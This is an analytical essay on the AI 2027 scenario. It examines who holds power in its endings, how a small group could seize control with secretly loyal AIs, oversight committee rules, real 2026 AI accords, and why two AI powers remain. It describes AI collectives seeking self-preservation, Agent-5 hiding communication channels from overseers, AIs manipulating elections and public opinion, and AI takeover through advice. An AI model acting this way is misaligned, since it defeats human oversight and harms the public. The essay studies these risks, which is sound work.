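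Countries then join a highly federal world government. It is called the United Nations, but the United States obviously controls it. At about the same time, rockets begin taking people to settle the solar system. The July deal has already assigned most of the resources in space to Safer-4.

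## Who is in control at the end of the slowdown ending?

Safer-4 takes orders from people, so its share of space effectively belongs to whoever gives the orders. In 2028 the Oversight Committee, which by then has ten to twenty members, gives them. The committee has a better claim than any other group of humans to be in control at the end of the slowdown ending. But it must follow a treaty it cannot change, because Consensus-1 enforces the treaty whatever the committee orders. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee later hands power to elected institutions.

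### How a small group could take power

The committee gains much of its power in November 2027, when the President merges rival American AI companies into OpenBrain. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rival companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in return for places in the merged project.

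If OpenBrain's AIs are aligned, they will follow human orders, but the Spec is vague about whose. It seems to put company leadership at the top of the chain of command. Some of the leaders fantasise about taking over the world, but see this as self-defence. A chief executive might tell himself that he has to act before the President secures the AIs' personal loyalty. The President might think it crazy that an unelected chief executive controls them.

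Kokotajlo and colleagues begin their appendix on power grabs with a military coup. Once robots and drones are stronger than human armies, soldiers can't stop a coup by refusing to take part, because the AIs that design and pilot the machines determine who wins. A leader could also take power by political means. He could replace his subordinates with loyal AIs, get better strategic advice than any human could give, and deny that advice to his rivals or have the AIs mislead them. Elections might continue, but the AIs would either fake the results or manipulate public opinion well enough to make faking them unnecessary.

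All of this requires AIs that obey the plotters. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, and those AIs could pass the loyalty on to each new model. An official could also use his position openly, as a President would by claiming command of all military AIs. If the Spec tells the AIs to obey the chief executive, he can use that authority to order them to build successors that secretly obey him, which probably wouldn't be illegal. A dictator who took power this way could use AIs to replace everyone who had helped him. The appendix refers to a longer April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

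Nobody in the story attempts a coup in 2027. Some of the people who could do it have scruples. Others fear that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them. The second fear is reasonable, because plotters have to keep other humans from watching their AIs too closely, and that would benefit a misaligned AI. OpenBrain's newer models also reason in readable English, so the methods that reveal misaligned thoughts would reveal hidden loyalties too.

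### The committee's rules

The committee responds by writing down who is in charge. It now has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec. Its formally approved orders outrank those of individual project leaders, which outrank those of anyone else on the project. The AIs are not supposed to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of all conversations with the most powerful models. This stops a member from secretly asking a superintelligence for help against the others.

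These rules cover some of the safeguards that Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in the appendix. They want automated researchers to refuse to change future AIs' goals in secret, and many humans to monitor any use of especially powerful capabilities. The story doesn't show the committee adopting two of their other suggestions. One is to train and test military AIs to refuse to help with coups. In a constitutional crisis, such an AI would follow its best interpretation of the law, or stay out and leave the matter to human soldiers. The other is to have transparent principles for how AIs choose what advice to give. The committee's rules mostly protect its members from each other, and would do much less to protect the public from a committee whose members agreed.

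It is unclear whether sign-off from the "full" committee means a unanimous vote. If it does, one member can stop the others from rewriting the Spec in their own favour, but can also block a plan to put the AIs under the control of Congress. If each member independently has a 10% chance of blocking such a plan, the chance that at least one of *n* members blocks it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 65% for ten members and 88% for twenty. These numbers are only an illustration, because real members would influence one another and the majority could pressure a holdout. If a simple majority is enough, as in the 6–4 vote on Agent-4, the committee could give power away more easily, but eleven members out of twenty could change the goals of every AI the project builds.

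### The 2028 election

By March 2028 Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee must decide who may use it. Some members think the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, since the public would benefit too. Others point out that the same argument applies to the government's opponents. The committee gives both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member who lost the argument might go to the press. It also expects Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee chooses the next president.

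The opposition candidate has few supporters on the committee, but in September enough members vote to keep the AI's help roughly equal for both sides. If the President can get advice on handling a crisis, his opponents can get the same advice and try to stop him from taking all the credit. At public meetings, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. When his opponent says Congress should control them, he replies that Congress would be too slow.

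Kokotajlo and colleagues call the election "mostly fair", which seems generous. The two campaigns get equal advice, but voters lack important information. The peace treaty with China is one of the main reasons for the Vice President's lead, and the public has seen only the decoy version. The smaller Safer-4 model released to the public in May had secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The election also doesn't decide who controls the AIs. An opposition win would presumably have changed who held the President's seat on the committee, but the executives would have kept theirs.

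### Who passes Bostrom's test?

A singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. By 2030, five candidates have some claim to being one.

| Candidate | Source of its power | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| The President | A seat on the committee and command of the armed forces | Needs the rest of the committee to change the Spec |
| World government | Formal authority over its member countries | The United States controls it |
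| Safer-∞ | Far greater abilities than any human, and a role as adviser to almost everyone | Follows human orders, if it is aligned |
| Oversight Committee | Authority over the Spec and over Safer-∞ | Cannot make the AIs break the treaty |
| Consensus-1 | Enforces the treaty on both sides | Has a duty only to the treaty |

The President and the world government are most clearly not in control. A President could become the highest authority only by taking control of the AIs from the rest of the committee, and the world government depends on the United States.

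Safer-∞ is harder to rule out as the one in control, since it could presumably overthrow the people who command it. Whether it is in control depends on what it would do if they overruled it on something important. In the race ending, Agent-5 also asks for permission, and officials almost always give it. An outside observer would see much the same behaviour in both endings, because the important difference is in the AIs' goals. AIs also wrote most of the evidence about Safer-4's goals.

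Although Safer-∞ is aligned, it could still make decisions in place of humans. In 2029 some people suggest asking it how humanity should live now that AIs do the work. Others object that because it is so persuasive, asking would amount to letting it choose. In the final scene, AIs running at thousands of times human speed discuss the meaning of existence and shape the values they will take into space.

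Consensus-1 fits the first half of Bostrom's definition best. Its duty to the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it, so neither government can use it to escape the agreement. But it doesn't set taxes on Earth or run public services, which the committee controls much more directly through Safer-∞. If the two conflicted, for example because the committee wanted to seize DeepCent-2's part of space, Consensus-1 should win. It is therefore the highest authority on a narrow set of questions, and the committee governs almost everything else on Earth.

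This still counts as one power, because Bostrom allows a singleton to contain many agents with different goals.

AI 2027 is inconsistent about the chips that are supposed to enforce the treaty. In July 2028, the American and Chinese AIs plan hardware that can run only Consensus-1, but in August the factories are making chips that can run only "treaty-compliant AIs". Under the July plan, the Safer models would run out of hardware as the old chips disappeared, yet copies of Safer-4 are helping to run the American government in October, and Safer-∞ is advising the public in 2029.

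The August description fits the rest of the story better. Under that description, Safer-∞ can run on the new chips as long as it obeys the treaty, which Consensus-1 enforces. Safer-∞ could also be an American version of Consensus-1, but then the committee's main adviser would put the treaty ahead of the committee. On either reading, once the old chips are gone, the committee has no large supply of AIs that would help it break the treaty.

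### Does DeepCent-2's property make it a second power?

The July deal gives DeepCent-2 a minority of the resources in space, which could still be an enormous amount. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The American-led United Nations could therefore control every country and still not be a singleton by his definition.

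Whether DeepCent-2 is independent depends on whether Consensus-1 can enforce the treaty in space. If it can, DeepCent-2 has valuable property there and can do research on it forever, but it can't build a fleet and take Safer-4's share. The deal then divides resources under a single authority. If DeepCent-2 can make its own chips and weapons where Consensus-1 can't stop it, the deal creates a second power that may later become dangerous.

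Distance makes enforcement harder. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star system, so an enforcer on Earth would learn about a violation there years after it happened. Copies of Consensus-1 would have to travel with both sides' expeditions and run on the hardware they build when they arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe this, but it would be a natural extension of the arrangement on Earth. Bostrom also allows for many singletons in the universe, each the only ruler of its region, if they are so far apart that they can never affect one another.

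It is also unclear whether DeepCent-2 remains an active party after China's chips are replaced. Consensus-1 might use DeepCent-2's share on its behalf, as a trustee would, which would leave DeepCent-2 with even less power. The most natural reading of the ending is therefore that there is one enforcer, Consensus-1, and two owners. This reading depends on Consensus-1 going wherever the owners go.

A single enforcer could also prevent a race to colonise space, which Bostrom lists among the problems a singleton could solve. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists use up the resources they are racing for. With fixed shares and a reliable enforcer, neither side has a reason to race.

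### Will the committee give up its power?

Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss this question in an appendix called "So who rules the future?". In 2028 the committee controls the AIs but leaves democratic politics mostly alone. They think this can't last, because AI has become so cheap that ordinary people can use it to investigate who really runs their country. They expect that once people understand the committee's power, they will demand its return to democratic institutions, and the committee will have to give up that power or use its AIs to end democracy.

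The committee could try to hide its power by letting the public use only AIs that conceal it. Kokotajlo and colleagues count permanent deception of this kind as subverting democracy, so their claim is partly a matter of definition, since a secret arrangement that lasted forever would count as a victory for the committee. Their argument shows that *open* democracy and a monopoly on superintelligence are hard to combine for long, but not that the public will find out about the committee's power.

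The committee's divisions could lead it to give up power. Some members may want power widely shared. If others plot against democracy, these members can tell the press or Congress, and Congress would probably demand control of the AIs. Congress couldn't do much against a united committee whose AIs already worked throughout government, industry and the military. But if the members disagree, the AIs won't serve only one faction, and Congress has some real influence. Members who might have supported a quiet takeover may not want to defend one in public.

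Congress would be a larger group, so it would be more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. It could then pass control to the public. If some members tried to keep power for themselves, others might delay them until the public could vote in the next election.

The committee has equally ordinary reasons to keep its power. Some members may have no moral objection to ruling and expect to win a power struggle. They could purge their opponents, outvote them or win them over with a share of the power. Members who broke the law on their way up may fear that a more open government would use superintelligent AI to investigate them. Safer-∞ could also make a takeover unusually easy. It might find a plan with no violence and almost no risk of failure, or one that kept elections going while steering public opinion towards whatever the committee wanted.

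Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible. They add that the members probably settled the matter among themselves by the end of 2028, because Safer-4 could already foresee the conflict. Members who know a struggle is coming have good reason to act or bargain early. By 2030 they probably all know whether their hold on power is secure, even if nobody outside the group does.

The committee seems to have kept its power at the end of the slowdown ending, though a handover could still come after 2030. The vote for equal AI help in September 2028 shows that the members who wanted a fair election still had enough support. But in 2029 a tiny circle of people still controls the AIs and ranks above even the richest businessmen. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, mostly limited to real crime, and Safer-∞ uses its skill at public relations to smooth over much of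 the possible dissent. The AI advisers on people's phones try to answer honestly, "except on certain topics".

### Objections to calling this the good ending

In a footnote to the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow the term "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means people with enough power to "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". They apply it to the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and to the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending. The committee is much less dangerous to human life than Agent-4, but it could have the same kind of power over future generations.

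Ordinary people have little leverage over whoever holds that power. The story compares the economy of 2029 to that of a poor country with huge oil fields, because almost all government revenue will soon come from the AI companies. A government in this position doesn't need its citizens as workers, and with robots and drones it doesn't need them as soldiers either. Most people in the story are far better off than before, but they depend on the continuing goodwill of people they can't remove. Bostrom warns that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever, so if that goodwill ended, the loss could be permanent.

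The Chinese people get elections, but two AIs have bargained over their country in secret. The committee asked whether the Spec should serve all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoided answering. DeepCent-2 was misaligned whatever Washington did, and a war might have killed many Chinese people. Those were good reasons to make a deal in July 2028, but they are weak reasons to keep its terms secret once the danger has passed.

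Bostrom suggests that countries could do better by agreeing on a singleton before anyone has a decisive lead, since the benefits might then be shared more fairly. In the slowdown ending, the settlement comes too late for that, and most of the shares depend on how strong each side is.

### Oversight of real AI companies in late 2026

No real body has powers close to the committee's. The closest American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

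*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. First, internal controls monitor models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats during training and use, and try to stop the models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team makes sure the controls work. Third, outside auditors assess the controls independently. Fourth, an independent committee of each company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The government has no formal way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering making it binding regulation.

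The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

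These checks deal mainly with AIs that misbehave. None of the four layers covers who may give an AI orders, who may change its goals, or whether rival politicians get the same help from it, all of which the fictional committee's rules are meant to settle. The real companies are still separate, which is a protection that the story removes in November 2027. An executive who made one company's AIs secretly loyal to him would still face five other signatories, several with their own advanced AIs.

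The federal government is also building its own capacity. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy across agencies, and Crowell & Moring expect it to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is investigating several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expect it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Unlike the accord, the investigation doesn't depend on the companies' consent.

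## Why are only two AI powers left by 2028?

In August 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent still have many competitors. Several American companies are building similar AIs, and about a fifth of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. A year later, the American and Chinese AIs settle the rivalry between themselves, and no one else has any influence over the outcome.

AI 2027 ends up with two contenders because of separate assumptions about research speed, chips, theft, company mergers and how copies of an AI behave. It doesn't argue that there must be exactly two. Some of the assumptions have much better support than others.

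### How a short lead becomes a large gap

In August 2027, OpenBrain's research moves 25 times as fast as it would without AI, and DeepCent's moves 10 times as fast. OpenBrain's lead therefore grows each month by the equivalent of 15 months of research without AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues put DeepCent only two months behind OpenBrain at that point. But if OpenBrain made those two months of progress at 25 times the ordinary speed, DeepCent would need five months to make the same progress at 10 times, and by then OpenBrain would be much further ahead. Five months is an upper estimate because OpenBrain was slower earlier in the summer.

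The other American companies are worse off. In July 2027 they release AIs nearly as capable as the ones OpenBrain had in January, when its multiplier was 3. At that multiplier, a company would need a year to make the progress OpenBrain makes in about six weeks. Their unreleased models may be better, but they would have to be much better to keep up.

| Date | OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent | Multipliers (OpenBrain, DeepCent) | Share of world AI computing power |
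|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Six months | Not given for DeepCent | China 12% |
| August 2027 | Two months | 25 and 10 | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months | Not given | Not given |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | Not given | OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Small | 200 and 150 | Not given |

By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain does research at 200 times the ordinary pace and DeepCent at 150 times. OpenBrain is now only a third faster, whereas it was two and a half times as fast the previous August. Even so, its lead grows by 50 months of ordinary research every month. It is unclear whether DeepCent's multiplier already accounts for American cyberattacks, which slow Chinese progress by 40%. If it doesn't, DeepCent's real multiplier is about 90 and OpenBrain is more than twice as fast.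 Kokotajlo and colleagues call all these figures highly uncertain.

A high multiplier doesn't guarantee a permanent lead, because it measures the speed of research, and any one approach eventually runs out of improvements to find. In an example from the scenario's appendix on the multiplier, ordinary researchers would exhaust an approach in five to ten years. A company with a multiplier of 100 would do so in 18 to 36 days. A rival with a multiplier of 50 would take 37 to 73 days, reaching the same limit at most about five weeks later.

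The leader keeps its advantage only if it has moved on to something better by then, or has used those weeks to stop its rival. AI 2027 assumes that something better is always available. In September 2027, Agent-4 makes about a year's progress every week and will soon approach the limits of its design, but Agent-5 will have a very different design. If the improvements stopped for a few months, some of the companies that fall behind in the story could catch up.

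### Who has the chips

Fast AI researchers still need computing power. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times faster. Together they speed up progress only about 50 times, because they have to wait for experiments to run. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a speedup much above 25 times requires superhuman judgement about which experiments are worth running.

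The multiplier also leaves out about half of AI progress, which comes from using more computing power rather than better algorithms. A company with few chips therefore runs fewer experiments and also trains smaller models.

In August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%. China has 10%, down from 12% a year earlier. The story usually treats all of China's share as DeepCent's, but according to a note, 60% of it is in the secure zone at Tianwan and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere. That would give DeepCent about 7.5% of the world total.

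These figures leave 20% for the rest of the world, which is as much as OpenBrain has and twice as much as China has. AI 2027 doesn't say who owns that share, and much of it may be hard to combine. Even in the United States, about 20 of the 70 percentage points are in small clusters, doing critical work, or too difficult to secure. Still, a group of rich countries that pooled half of the remaining 20% would match China's total.

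Such a group would have too few chips to overtake OpenBrain, but DeepCent has too few as well. In February 2028, after a merger has enlarged OpenBrain, DeepCent has about a fifth of its computing power but still does research three-quarters as fast. By the scenario's numbers, then, a power with a small share of the world's chips can stay close to the front if it already has an excellent model, which is the main thing other countries lack.

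### Theft keeps China in the race

DeepCent steals its excellent model. In mid-2026 it is six months behind OpenBrain, roughly level with OpenBrain's American competitors. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind, while those competitors still release AIs about six months behind OpenBrain's.

China outlasts OpenBrain's American competitors as an AI power in large part because it stole Agent-2. It also has a spy at OpenBrain, whom American agents wiretapping the company's staff catch in the summer of 2027. By then Beijing has learned how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. The American competitors have no such help in the story.

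China's other advantage is that its companies work together. AI 2027 names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the strong Chinese projects of 2025, any of which might have become a separate contender. In mid-2026, a group led by the fictional company DeepCent gets almost half of China's AI computing power and more than 80% of the country's new chips. The companies first share ideas, and by the end of the year they share model weights and divide jobs between their datacentres.

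After the theft of Agent-2, nobody else can easily catch up by stealing a model. OpenBrain closes many of its fast internet connections, so copying its best model by the same method would take more than three months. Its lead over DeepCent in August is only two months, so a thief would end up with a model older than the one DeepCent could build by itself. China could mount a much more intrusive operation, with a billion dollars and a thousand specialists, but few other governments could.

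Faster research also makes stolen models go out of date sooner. When OpenBrain's research runs at 25 times the ordinary speed, a one-month delay leaves a stolen model about two years of ordinary research behind. Spies still have to recruit people and avoid detection, and AI doesn't make that work 25 times faster.

China's place as the second power depends heavily on a single successful theft. Without it, OpenBrain's nearest competitor might have been another American company, which Washington could have dealt with by law.

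### The merger of the American companies

In August 2027 the White House makes plans in case America's lead shrinks. It could use the Defense Production Act to take the datacentres of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' leaders resisted, though the government might buy their cooperation.

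In the slowdown ending, the President carries out the plan after OpenBrain has used up its lead replacing Agent-4. Five American companies shut down their artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain.

The five companies together give up about 30% of the world's AI computing power. That averages six percentage points each, nearly as much as DeepCent's 7.5%. If only chips mattered, the United States would have had several contenders about as strong as China's only contender.

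In the race ending, OpenBrain never loses its lead, so the government doesn't need a merger. The safer slowdown ending therefore centralises American AI more than the reckless race ending does. OpenBrain's American competitors disappear from the race ending, presumably because their models are too old to matter beside Agent-5. That is plausible at a multiplier of 25 or more, but the story doesn't show it happening.

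Neither ending includes full nationalisation. Astral Codex Ten predicts that governments will treat AI companies much like uranium miners, as private businesses with dangerous products. The merger goes further by ending competition among the leading American companies, but their executives keep a share of the power.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes that such a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and a government that wants AGI for national security can sign contracts with several companies.

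The essay also lists ways to stop the leading company from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Outsiders could oversee how it trains and uses its AIs, or the government could make it sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.)

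A rough calculation suggests that this last rule might have left several more contenders in AI 2027's race. In the scenario's appendix example, ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year. At that rate a tenfold fall takes about 3.3 years, or about seven weeks with a multiplier of 25. The rule would then keep every American competitor within about seven weeks of OpenBrain, which is closer than DeepCent is in August 2027. The calculation ignores new chips and diminishing returns, and the buyers would still need enough computing power to run what they bought.

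A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could extend the American lead and give the United States more time to pause. But Forethought warns that China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. In AI 2027, the Chinese companies merge before the American ones do, so the United States risks less by following.

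The essay also warns that a country that merges its companies to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down when it needs to. This warning fits the story better. OpenBrain regains a lead after the merger, but in April 2028 it refuses to give its alignment team more time because DeepCent is close behind.

Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. This conclusion depends on misalignment being the smaller danger, and Forethought puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%. Someone who thought such a catastrophe was far more likely could reasonably accept the merger, since OpenBrain needs the extra chips to recover after replacing Agent-4.

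The merger in AI 2027 gives other countries no share in the leading project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a wider alternative in which governments develop AGI together, which could give those countries a share.

### Why other countries hardly count

America's allies could have become contenders, or at least partners, if they had known what OpenBrain was doing. OpenBrain has promised to let Britain's AI Security Institute see its models before deployment. But OpenBrain counts only outside release as deployment and keeps Agent-3 inside the company, so in May 2027 the British government doesn't know about Agent-3. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there.

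In August the White House gives the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3. These countries can ask the AI questions, but they still aren't independent, because they don't have its weights and can't use it to build a better AI without OpenBrain's permission. Two months later they learn from the leak about Agent-4 that their copies were out of date.

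Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, which could in principle give Taiwan some influence over the race. In the story, Taiwan is only something for the two large powers to fight over.

Nuclear weapons are a more serious problem for the idea that only two powers are left. Russia has no competitive AI in 2028, but it would be hard to overrule because it could destroy American cities. In AI 2027, American officials wonder in August 2027 whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. The race ending's examples of new weapons include a few thousand undersea drones that could find and follow nuclear submarines, then attack them all at once. The United States and China also build better missile interceptors.

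If weapons like these worked, a country without advanced AI could no longer rely on its nuclear arsenal. But AI 2027 never shows anyone using them against Russia or estimates how well they would work. America's power advantage over Russia is therefore less certain than its lead in AI. The weapons would have to work very well, since a few surviving missiles might be enough to keep Russia independent.

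### Can a small lead become decisive?

A power can fall behind and still keep its independence. A small lead removes other powers only if the leader becomes strong enough to overrule them before they catch up.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom connects the number of leading projects to how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes weeks and the nearest competitor is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. AI 2027 falls between these cases, with a change that takes most of a year. That is long enough for a competitor two months behind to take part, but one nine months behind would find it very hard to do so.

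Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that a fairly gradual change could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that, since industrialisation began, a 30-year technological lead would probably have let one power defeat the rest. At that pace of AI development, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and they can keep their discoveries secret.

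In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew an important step of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader is *D* ideas ahead and its rival discovers *v* ideas a year, the rival needs *D*/*v* years to catch up. When everyone works ten times faster and *D* stays the same, a three-year lead shrinks to less than four months.

He compares the companies to two identical cars speeding up on the same ramp, one three seconds ahead. If each company depends only on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds gets much smaller.

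It is therefore crucial how much the leader depends on public research, and in AI 2027 OpenBrain soon depends on very little of it. In early 2026, competitors match Agent-0 within months, and one of them releases its own model's weights for anyone to use. But from Agent-2 onwards, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, and its AIs make most of its discoveries.

The *Review of Soft Takeoff* suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a change lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. OpenBrain seems to pass that mark. If OpenBrain, DeepCent and five American competitors would all do the same amount of research without AI, and AI multiplies that amount by 25 for OpenBrain, 10 for DeepCent and 3 for each of the others, then OpenBrain does half of the total. The 3 is a guess based on the models the competitors have released,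 and the 30% is only Kokotajlo's intuition, but OpenBrain's share is comfortably above it.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave a different way to tell when a small lead matters. He said that the ratios of power between AIs stay the same if they all grow exponentially, but a small lead keeps widening if growth is faster than exponential.

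For example, suppose two AIs follow the same path, one six months ahead of the other. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, starting with a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable after 12 months, twice as capable after 18, and almost five times as capable after 22 and a half, even though its lead is still six months.

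Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap. Whoever first discovers nanotechnology, or an algorithm that helps as much as having a hundred times more computing power, could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

In AI 2027, growth is faster than exponential for most of 2027 because each new model speeds up work on the next. This is the strongest support for the claim that most companies and countries fall out of contention, but it doesn't rule out China. By the rule in Kokotajlo's 2019 post, OpenBrain's two-month lead would equal 30 years of progress only if military technology advanced about 180 times faster than normal. OpenBrain's multiplier passes 180 in February 2028, but it applies to algorithms, and robots and missiles still have to be built in factories.

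Astral Codex Ten compares one-sided AI power to a time when only one country has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them. In both endings, the United States never gets that far ahead of China before the two AIs make their deal. Its lead is large enough to frighten Beijing, but a war would still be dangerous.

But a leader might not have to win a war. According to the *Review of Soft Takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over its own government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, probably after its AIs had taken over the company. The race ending follows this idea closely, since Agent-5 gains control of America by giving advice.

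### Could others defend themselves?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument but questions whether the leading AI could use its advantage to defeat everyone else. He considers biological weapons, hacking and persuasion, and thinks none of them is certain to succeed. The people under attack would also have far better technology than people have today.

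He is mainly objecting to the killing of humanity in the race ending, but his point also affects how many powers remain. If defence improves as fast as attack, a country can be well behind in AI and still be impossible to conquer. The world could then keep several independent powers even with a clear leader.

A common reply is that a superintelligent AI would choose a better method than any humans can think of, so showing that three particular methods might fail isn't reassuring. This is a reasonable warning against relying on a list of methods, but a weaker argument for a single winner, because other countries might have superhuman AIs thinking of better defences.

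AI 2027's plot contains a stronger answer to Buterin's objection. Advanced defences protect people only if someone they can trust controls them, but in the race ending, misaligned AIs design the weapons on both sides. By the time Consensus-1 attacks, it also runs the factories that would have to make the defences. Buterin's objection is therefore more convincing for 2027, when governments could still have built defences with AIs they understood, than for 2030.

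Access to good AIs also matters, because a country could defend itself much better with a model a few months old than with no advanced model. Secrecy, tighter security and the American merger make such models harder to get, so the assumptions that remove competitors also leave countries less able to defend themselves. The rule about selling older weights would help preserve competitors and strengthen countries' defences.

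Kokotajlo, who reposted Buterin's essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) to comment on it, agrees with Buterin that slower progress would leave more time to develop defensive technology. Buterin noted in July 2025 that the length of tasks AIs could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AIs wouldn't be able to do the equivalent of a whole human career until the mid-2030s. The pace has since increased. In January 2026, METR, a research group that measures it, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would leave defenders much less time than Buterin's figure did.

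### Half a million copies, one power

Each of the two remaining AIs has hundreds of thousands of copies. AI 2027 counts all of an AI's copies as a single actor. People at OpenBrain start to talk this way too, saying "Agent-4 did this" when they mean the whole collective.

Kokotajlo and colleagues justify this partly by how the copies treat their own survival. A single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, because shutdowns are routine in research and resisting them would get in the way. But the collective wants to survive and gain influence, as companies and government departments do. A single copy has little reason to rebel against the others, because it has no interests of its own.

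According to the same note, however, medium-sized groups of copies inside the collective also try to preserve themselves and gain resources. Factions in human organisations begin this way. Two groups of copies with different jobs might want the same chips, and each might think its own work is more important. AI 2027 assumes that such rivalries stay small, which is plausible over a few weeks but much less certain over the decades of subjective time the copies soon experience.

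Communication also keeps an AI's copies working together. In the slowdown ending, copies of Agent-4 contradict each other once OpenBrain has isolated them. In the race ending, Agent-5 has prepared for isolation. Some of its copies work on secure government systems and are supposed to keep secrets from the rest, but it has built in hidden ways for them to pass on anything important.

Copies could also cooperate on a large scale without being a single actor. If most of an AI's copies joined an attack, it could still be very dangerous, but people might be able to use the copies that didn't join to detect or stop it.

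Starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee that AIs will be loyal to the same side either. For much of 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent both use copies of Agent-2. The copies start out identical, but DeepCent retrains its own, and each company's copies help it compete with the other.

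## Why would two hostile AIs make a deal, and could it bind them?

In both endings, two AIs with no reason to trust each other agree on terms and build a third AI to enforce them. Either one could have attacked instead, or accepted the terms and then broken them. A standard theory of war gives good reasons to expect them to want a deal. It is much less certain that they could hold each other to it, and if they couldn't, two powers would remain.

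### Why a deal is better than a fight

War is wasteful even for the winner. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that a good explanation of a war therefore has to show both what each side hoped to win and why the two sides couldn't agree on a settlement that was better for both than fighting.

In Fearon's model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the stronger side wins the whole prize with probability *p*. War would also inflict losses of *c*₁ on the stronger side and *c*₂ on the weaker, measured in the same units as the prize. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c*₁ to the stronger side and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to the weaker. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger side more than *p* − *c*₁ and less than *p* + *c*₂ is better for both than war. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

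Suppose the American AI would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 to the American AI and 0.1 to the Chinese one. If they instead divide the prize 0.8 to 0.2, each is 0.1 better off, and any split that gives the American AI between 0.7 and 0.9 leaves both better off than war.

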